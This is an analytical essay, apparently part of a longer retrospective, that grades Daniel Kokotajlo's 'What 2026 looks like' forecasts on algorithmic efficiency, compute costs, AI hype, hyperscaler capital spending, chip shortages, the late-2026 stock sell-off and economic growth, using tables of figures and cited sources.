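Kokotajlo badly underestimated the gain from algorithms. Scott Alexander, in his 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, put algorithmic progress at around 200% a year. At that rate, a developer can get the same result each year with a third of the compute needed the year before, and with 1/243 of the original amount after five years. Kokotajlo's tenfold gain over five years is equivalent to 58% a year. He was still closer than Cotra, whose rates imply a gain of only three to six times over the same period.

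The price of compute is harder to check because published cost estimates are based on different methods. Dividing each model's training compute by its estimated cost gives a rough series for compute per dollar.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost | FLOP per dollar | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1×10^23 | $4.6 million | 6.8×10^16 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1×10^25 | $78 million | 2.7×10^17 | 4 times |
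| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | 5.0×10^25 | $191 million | 2.6×10^17 | 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8×10^25 | $170 million | 2.2×10^17 | 3 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 | $500 million | 1.0×10^18 | 15 times |

A dollar bought three or four times as much compute for the models up to 2024 as it had for GPT-3, which is about what Cotra's trend implies for five years. Kokotajlo's forecast of a tenfold gain was too high on that evidence. But Grok 4 is the only model in the table from the year he was forecasting, and by its figures a tenfold gain was slightly too low. Both of those figures are rough, so the safest reading is that he was too high by a factor of three at most.

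That hardly affects the product, because the error on algorithms is so much larger:

- With the lower price gain: 243 × 3.3 ≈ 800, so the billion-dollar run would cost about $1.2 million.
- With the higher price gain: 243 × 15 ≈ 3,600, so it would cost about $0.3 million.

His hundredfold fall was too small by a factor of somewhere between 8 and 36.

The 243-fold gain may be too high, however. At GPT-3's price per FLOP, a billion dollars in 2020 would have bought 6.8×10^25 FLOP. If the whole gain applied, a developer in 2025 could match that run with 2.8×10^23 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-3 used. Nobody trained a model anywhere near that large with 2020 methods, so there is no actual run to compare. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and a great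 deal in large ones. An annual rate measured on large models could therefore exaggerate the savings available to a run as small as GPT-3's. Even so, Kokotajlo's tenfold figure would be correct only if the true rate were less than a third of Alexander's.

The estimate also leaves out most of what happened in 2025. Kokotajlo was writing about pre-training, and the tenfold saving that Epoch attributes to reasoning techniques came from changes in post-training.

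### Willingness to spend

Kokotajlo seems to have been right that companies would spend a little less on a single run than Cotra expected. Grok 4 cost about half the $1 billion in her trend for 2025, and according to Epoch, GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4. Other leading models cost far less. In a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

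The record for 2026 is less certain. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $100 million, and Nesov's working figure for Fable 5.0 implies a cost of $300 million. The earlier estimate for Mythos 5 implies $1.3 billion, the only one of these costs above $1 billion.

Companies held back even though they were willing to pay for compute. Using projections reported by The Information, Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research and training compute in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. A training run as expensive as Grok 4's would have cost less than 6% of the 2025 total. Most of the money still went to experiments and other development work.

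## 2022 to 2026: hype, chip supply and capital spending

The owners of the largest data centres spent far more than OpenAI's $9 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together put more than $400 billion into property and equipment in 2025. *What 2026 looks like* gives no figure for total investment, and the only investment surge it predicts before 2026 is in venture capital for startups in 2023. It predicts that hype builds in 2022, is "insane" in 2023, fades in 2024 and grows again in 2026, when the stock market goes "crazy", chips run short and investment surges.

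### Users, funding and revenue

Hype has no unit, but some of the things that usually go with it do.

| Year | ChatGPT's weekly users | Venture funding for AI | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Launched 30 November | $46 billion | $15 billion | Very small |
| 2023 | 100 million (November) | $56 billion | $48 billion | About $2 billion |
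| 2024 | 300 million (December) | Over $100 billion | $115 billion | About $7 billion |
| 2025 | 800 million (October) | About $200 billion | $194 billion | About $30 billion |
| 2026 | 900 million (February) | No full-year figure | No full-year figure | $100 billion (July) |

OpenAI reported the user counts. The venture figures come from Crunchbase, which tracks startup deals and revises its totals as it learns of more. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its 2022 figure covers the year to January 2023. Benjamin Todd calculated the July 2026 revenue figure in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). The earlier revenue figures are approximate year-end rates based on company statements and press reports.

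The hype Kokotajlo forecast for 2022 arrived only at the end of the year. He had predicted that people would pay for chatbots that year because they were fun, but ChatGPT was released on 30 November and had no paid version until February 2023. In a later comment under *What 2026 looks like*, he admitted he had felt "mildly bad" about building the story around chatbots until he saw how people received ChatGPT.

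Kokotajlo's word "insane" is a fair description of the hype in 2023. Nvidia's data-centre revenue tripled, and AI startups raised more money even though total venture funding fell sharply. Every figure in the table was higher a year later.

### Did the hype fade in 2024?

There is a reasonable case that it did. In June 2024 Goldman Sachs asked in the title of a report whether generative AI meant "too much spend, too little benefit". The same month David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, estimated the revenue the industry would need to justify its purchases. He took Nvidia's expected data-centre sales of about $150 billion a year, doubled them to cover buildings, energy and other costs, and doubled them again so that the companies renting the computers could earn a normal margin. The result was $600 billion a year, at a time when OpenAI's annual revenue was less than $4 billion.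 Technology shares fell in July and early August.

Microsoft hesitated too. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, in late 2024 the company slowed its data-centre building, abandoned large leases and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly. It reversed that guidance a quarter later.

Kokotajlo attributed the fading hype to slower growth, writing that chatbots' userbase was "mostly captured already". But ChatGPT's weekly users tripled between November 2023 and December 2024 and more than doubled again by October 2025, so in 2024 most of its users had yet to join. Venture funding and the two developers' revenue also grew faster in 2024 than fading hype would suggest.

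The LessWrong user who graded the vignette in February 2025 listed this claim as one of the two that seemed furthest off, but a commenter called it "completely on the money". The commenter has a point about the way many investors and journalists talked in mid-2024, but the grader was closer to right about what users and investors did.

The forecast that the chatbot market would exceed $7.4 billion in 2026 was in effect also too low. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about that much, though some of it came from programming tools and business software that a 2021 market report would not have counted as chatbots.

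### Capital expenditure

Spending on data centres hardly followed the vignette's cycle. The table gives the companies' cash purchases of property and equipment in billions of dollars, with their guidance for 2026.

| Company | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 24.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | 61.1 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 83.0 | 131.8 | About 220 |
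| Microsoft | 23.2 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 55.6 | 83.1 | 170 |
| Meta | 18.7 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 37.3 | 69.7 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | About 3 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 10.7 | 35.5 | About 50 |
| Total | About 131 | 158 | 154 | 239 | 411 | About 770–790 |

These figures come from the companies' filings, partly through edgar.tools' *Alphabet Inc* for Alphabet, TickerLeague for Amazon and *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure* for Meta. (A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centres on the largest scale.) The totals are within 2% of those in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Oracle's quarters end a month before the other companies', and its guidance is for the year to May 2026. The other companies' guidance comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a count that Charles Fitzgerald updates every quarter.

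The 2026 column is not strictly comparable with the rest because some companies' guidance includes finance leases, which are long leases that work much like buying on credit. Including them raises Microsoft's 2025 spending from $83 billion to $118 billion. Platformonomics includes them throughout and puts the four largest spenders' total at $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Their 2026 guidance of $720–740 billion would be about 75% above the 2025 total.

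In 2023, when the vignette's hype is at its height, spending fell slightly because Amazon and Meta cut back. Google's spending didn't speed up much until more than a year after ChatGPT's release. In 2024, when the hype is supposed to fade, the five companies spent 55% more than the year before, and in 2025 they spent 72% more than in 2024. The vignette was off by about two years as a guide to when spending would rise.

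The rise has been steady. In *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, Epoch AI fitted a curve to the five companies' quarterly spending, including leases, and found growth of 72% a year from the spring of 2023 to the end of 2025. Extending that trend, it projected $770 billion for 2026, which is close to the companies' guidance. Fitzgerald found that the four largest spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

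Not all of this spending is for AI, and the companies do not publish AI's share. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex &gt; $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put it at roughly 75% of the spending then forecast for 2026. If none of the 2022 total of $158 billion was for AI, and non-AI spending stayed at that level, AI's share would be 62% in 2025 and about 80% in 2026, so 75% is plausible.

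Amazon is the main reason for caution in treating capital spending as AI investment. Almost $40 billion of its 2025 spending went on its retail business and other activities outside its cloud division, AWS. EcomCrew's *Amazon Q4 2025 Earnings Surge on AWS Growth and AI Investment* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, cited robotics and satellites as well as AI when he announced the original $200 billion plan for 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, or 65%, and AWS also serves customers who have nothing to do with AI.

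### Why spending outgrew the largest training runs

Grok 4's training run cost around $500 million, about 0.1% of what the five companies spent on property and equipment in 2025. Individual training runs could stay the same size for years without much effect on that total.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developers best known for large runs, used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The five large companies owned 71% of it at the end of that year, up from 63% in early 2024, as Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases. They rent some of it to the AI developers and other cloud customers and use some themselves. Google, for example, divides its hardware among search, YouTube, its cloud business and its AI models.

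The final training run is a small part of even an AI developer's own spending. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, the final run of most 2026 Claude models would have cost less than $100 million, or 1% of that quarter's spending. On Nesov's higher working figure for Fable 5.0, the share would still be only 3%. The rest pays for experiments, other training and, increasingly, running the models for customers.

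Customer demand has been hard to meet. Epoch found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Meta told investors that its Muse model was "very compute-intensive to run", though the company expected to make the model more than ten times cheaper within a year.

Kokotajlo's vignette includes part of this explanation. He forecast that in 2025 developers would let models run for longer before answering, which takes more computing per answer and therefore more chips. But he did not forecast the resulting spending. His developers of 2024 spend their money on fine-tuning and distilling instead of on bigger models, and he gives no sign that they would need far more hardware to serve the models they had.

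### Chip supply

In August 2021 the world was short of chips for cars, games consoles and much else. Kokotajlo expected the shortage to ease in 2024 because the industry would have had time to build "lots of new fabs", and he ruled out a drop in demand as the cause. The general shortage eased sooner, in 2022 and 2023, largely because people bought fewer phones and computers, but the shortage of AI chips got worse.

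The new fabs were late. The LessWrong grader found seven that had opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three of them seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced kind. Collier told Kokotajlo that almost all the new fabs had been delayed and that she thought none was in production in 2024. That slightly overstates the delay, since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started volume production at its first Arizona fab at the end of 2024, but this was far too late to relieve any shortage that year.

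More processor fabs might not have helped much anyway. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two other bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025: high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one unit.

Supply still grew quickly, but a shortage persisted because demand grew faster. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Kokotajlo was right that the chip conflict between the United States and China would do little to slow hardware overall.

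His forecast of a new shortage in 2026 looks better. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that, according to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and AI orders were taking about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. Memory makers need years to build fabs, much as he wrote. The shortage was new for buyers of ordinary electronics, who had had a few easier years, but for buyers of AI chips it continued the earlier one.

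He was less accurate about where the capital would go. In the vignette, large sums go into fabs, but most of the construction has been of data centres. In January 2026 TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI processors, planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, less than a tenth of what the four largest data-centre owners intend to spend. Some of the owners' money reaches chipmakers, who can use it to build fabs.

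Kokotajlo conceded the point about fabs and also agreed with Collier that he had overestimated how much AI would help with chip design. She then asked whether people with his views tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. He called that a myth and said fabs were only one example. Delays in one industry are weak evidence for a general rule, but fabs are the main thing people have to build in his story, and AI forecasts that rely on faster chip production have the same problem.

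### The boom of 2026 and the sell-off

"The stock market is going crazy" was a reasonable description of most of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record in October, nearly a fifth above its level at the start of the year.

AI shares then fell. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq had its steepest one-day drop since June on 22 October. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reported that Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value after it published its results the following week. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell a further 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood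 at 24,187, still about 4% above its end-2025 level.

Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion in the same quarter, but its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was negative $9.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Epoch AI had projected that the five companies' combined free cash flow would turn negative around the third quarter of 2026, because their capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and their cash from operations by 23%. In that quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than they took in.

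Cahn's 2024 calculation helps explain why investors were worried. If it is applied to Nvidia's $194 billion of data-centre revenue in the year to January 2026, the industry would need almost $800 billion a year from its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July. Other companies also earn money from AI, and the chips will last for several years, so the gap does not show that the spending was a mistake. But revenue has to keep growing very fast to justify it.

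The sell-off doesn't refute the vignette. Kokotajlo gave no months or price levels, share prices ended higher than they began, and the companies planned to spend even more in 2027. Fitzgerald thought a combined trillion dollars was likely. But the order of events in the vignette is wrong. Kokotajlo described the excitement of 2026 as a recovery after a lull, whereas the real boom had been running for more than three years by the time of the sell-off.

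### Economic growth

Kokotajlo forecast that any effect of AI on GDP would be too small to detect in 2024, and that AI products would not have accelerated world growth by 2026. The investment boom makes these forecasts harder to judge, because building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone finds the AI useful.

The effect on US economic growth was visible by 2025. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) credited AI investment with driving growth in 2025 and expected it to contribute more in 2026. The economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in information-processing equipment and software, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025.

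That calculation overstates AI's contribution. It covers all such equipment and software and does not subtract imports, and some of the money would otherwise have been spent on other things. The spending totals give a rough upper limit. The four largest companies spent $165 billion more in 2025 than in 2024, about 0.5% of US GDP, and their guidance implies an increase of about 1% of GDP in 2026. The true contribution must be smaller because many of the chips come from Taiwan and some of the data centres are abroad.

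The 2026 increase is less than 0.3% of world GDP. World growth was a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025, no faster than in the 2010s, so the forecast about world growth has been right so far. Kokotajlo was probably too hard on himself when he told Collier that it was an example of underestimating AI. He remembered it as a claim that AI would produce no GDP growth in 2026, but he had written only that AI would not speed up world growth.

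His other example is stronger. The vignette predicted that "hundreds of millions" of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he told her the number was already in the billions. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February. "Billions" may overstate it, but the forecast was still too low, and he concluded that he had "slightly underestimated" how far AI would spread.

He also said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years, referring to the technical steps from chatbots to agents, where his dates were close. The years are often the weakest part of his forecasts about money and chips. He predicted the investment surge too late and the new fabs too early.
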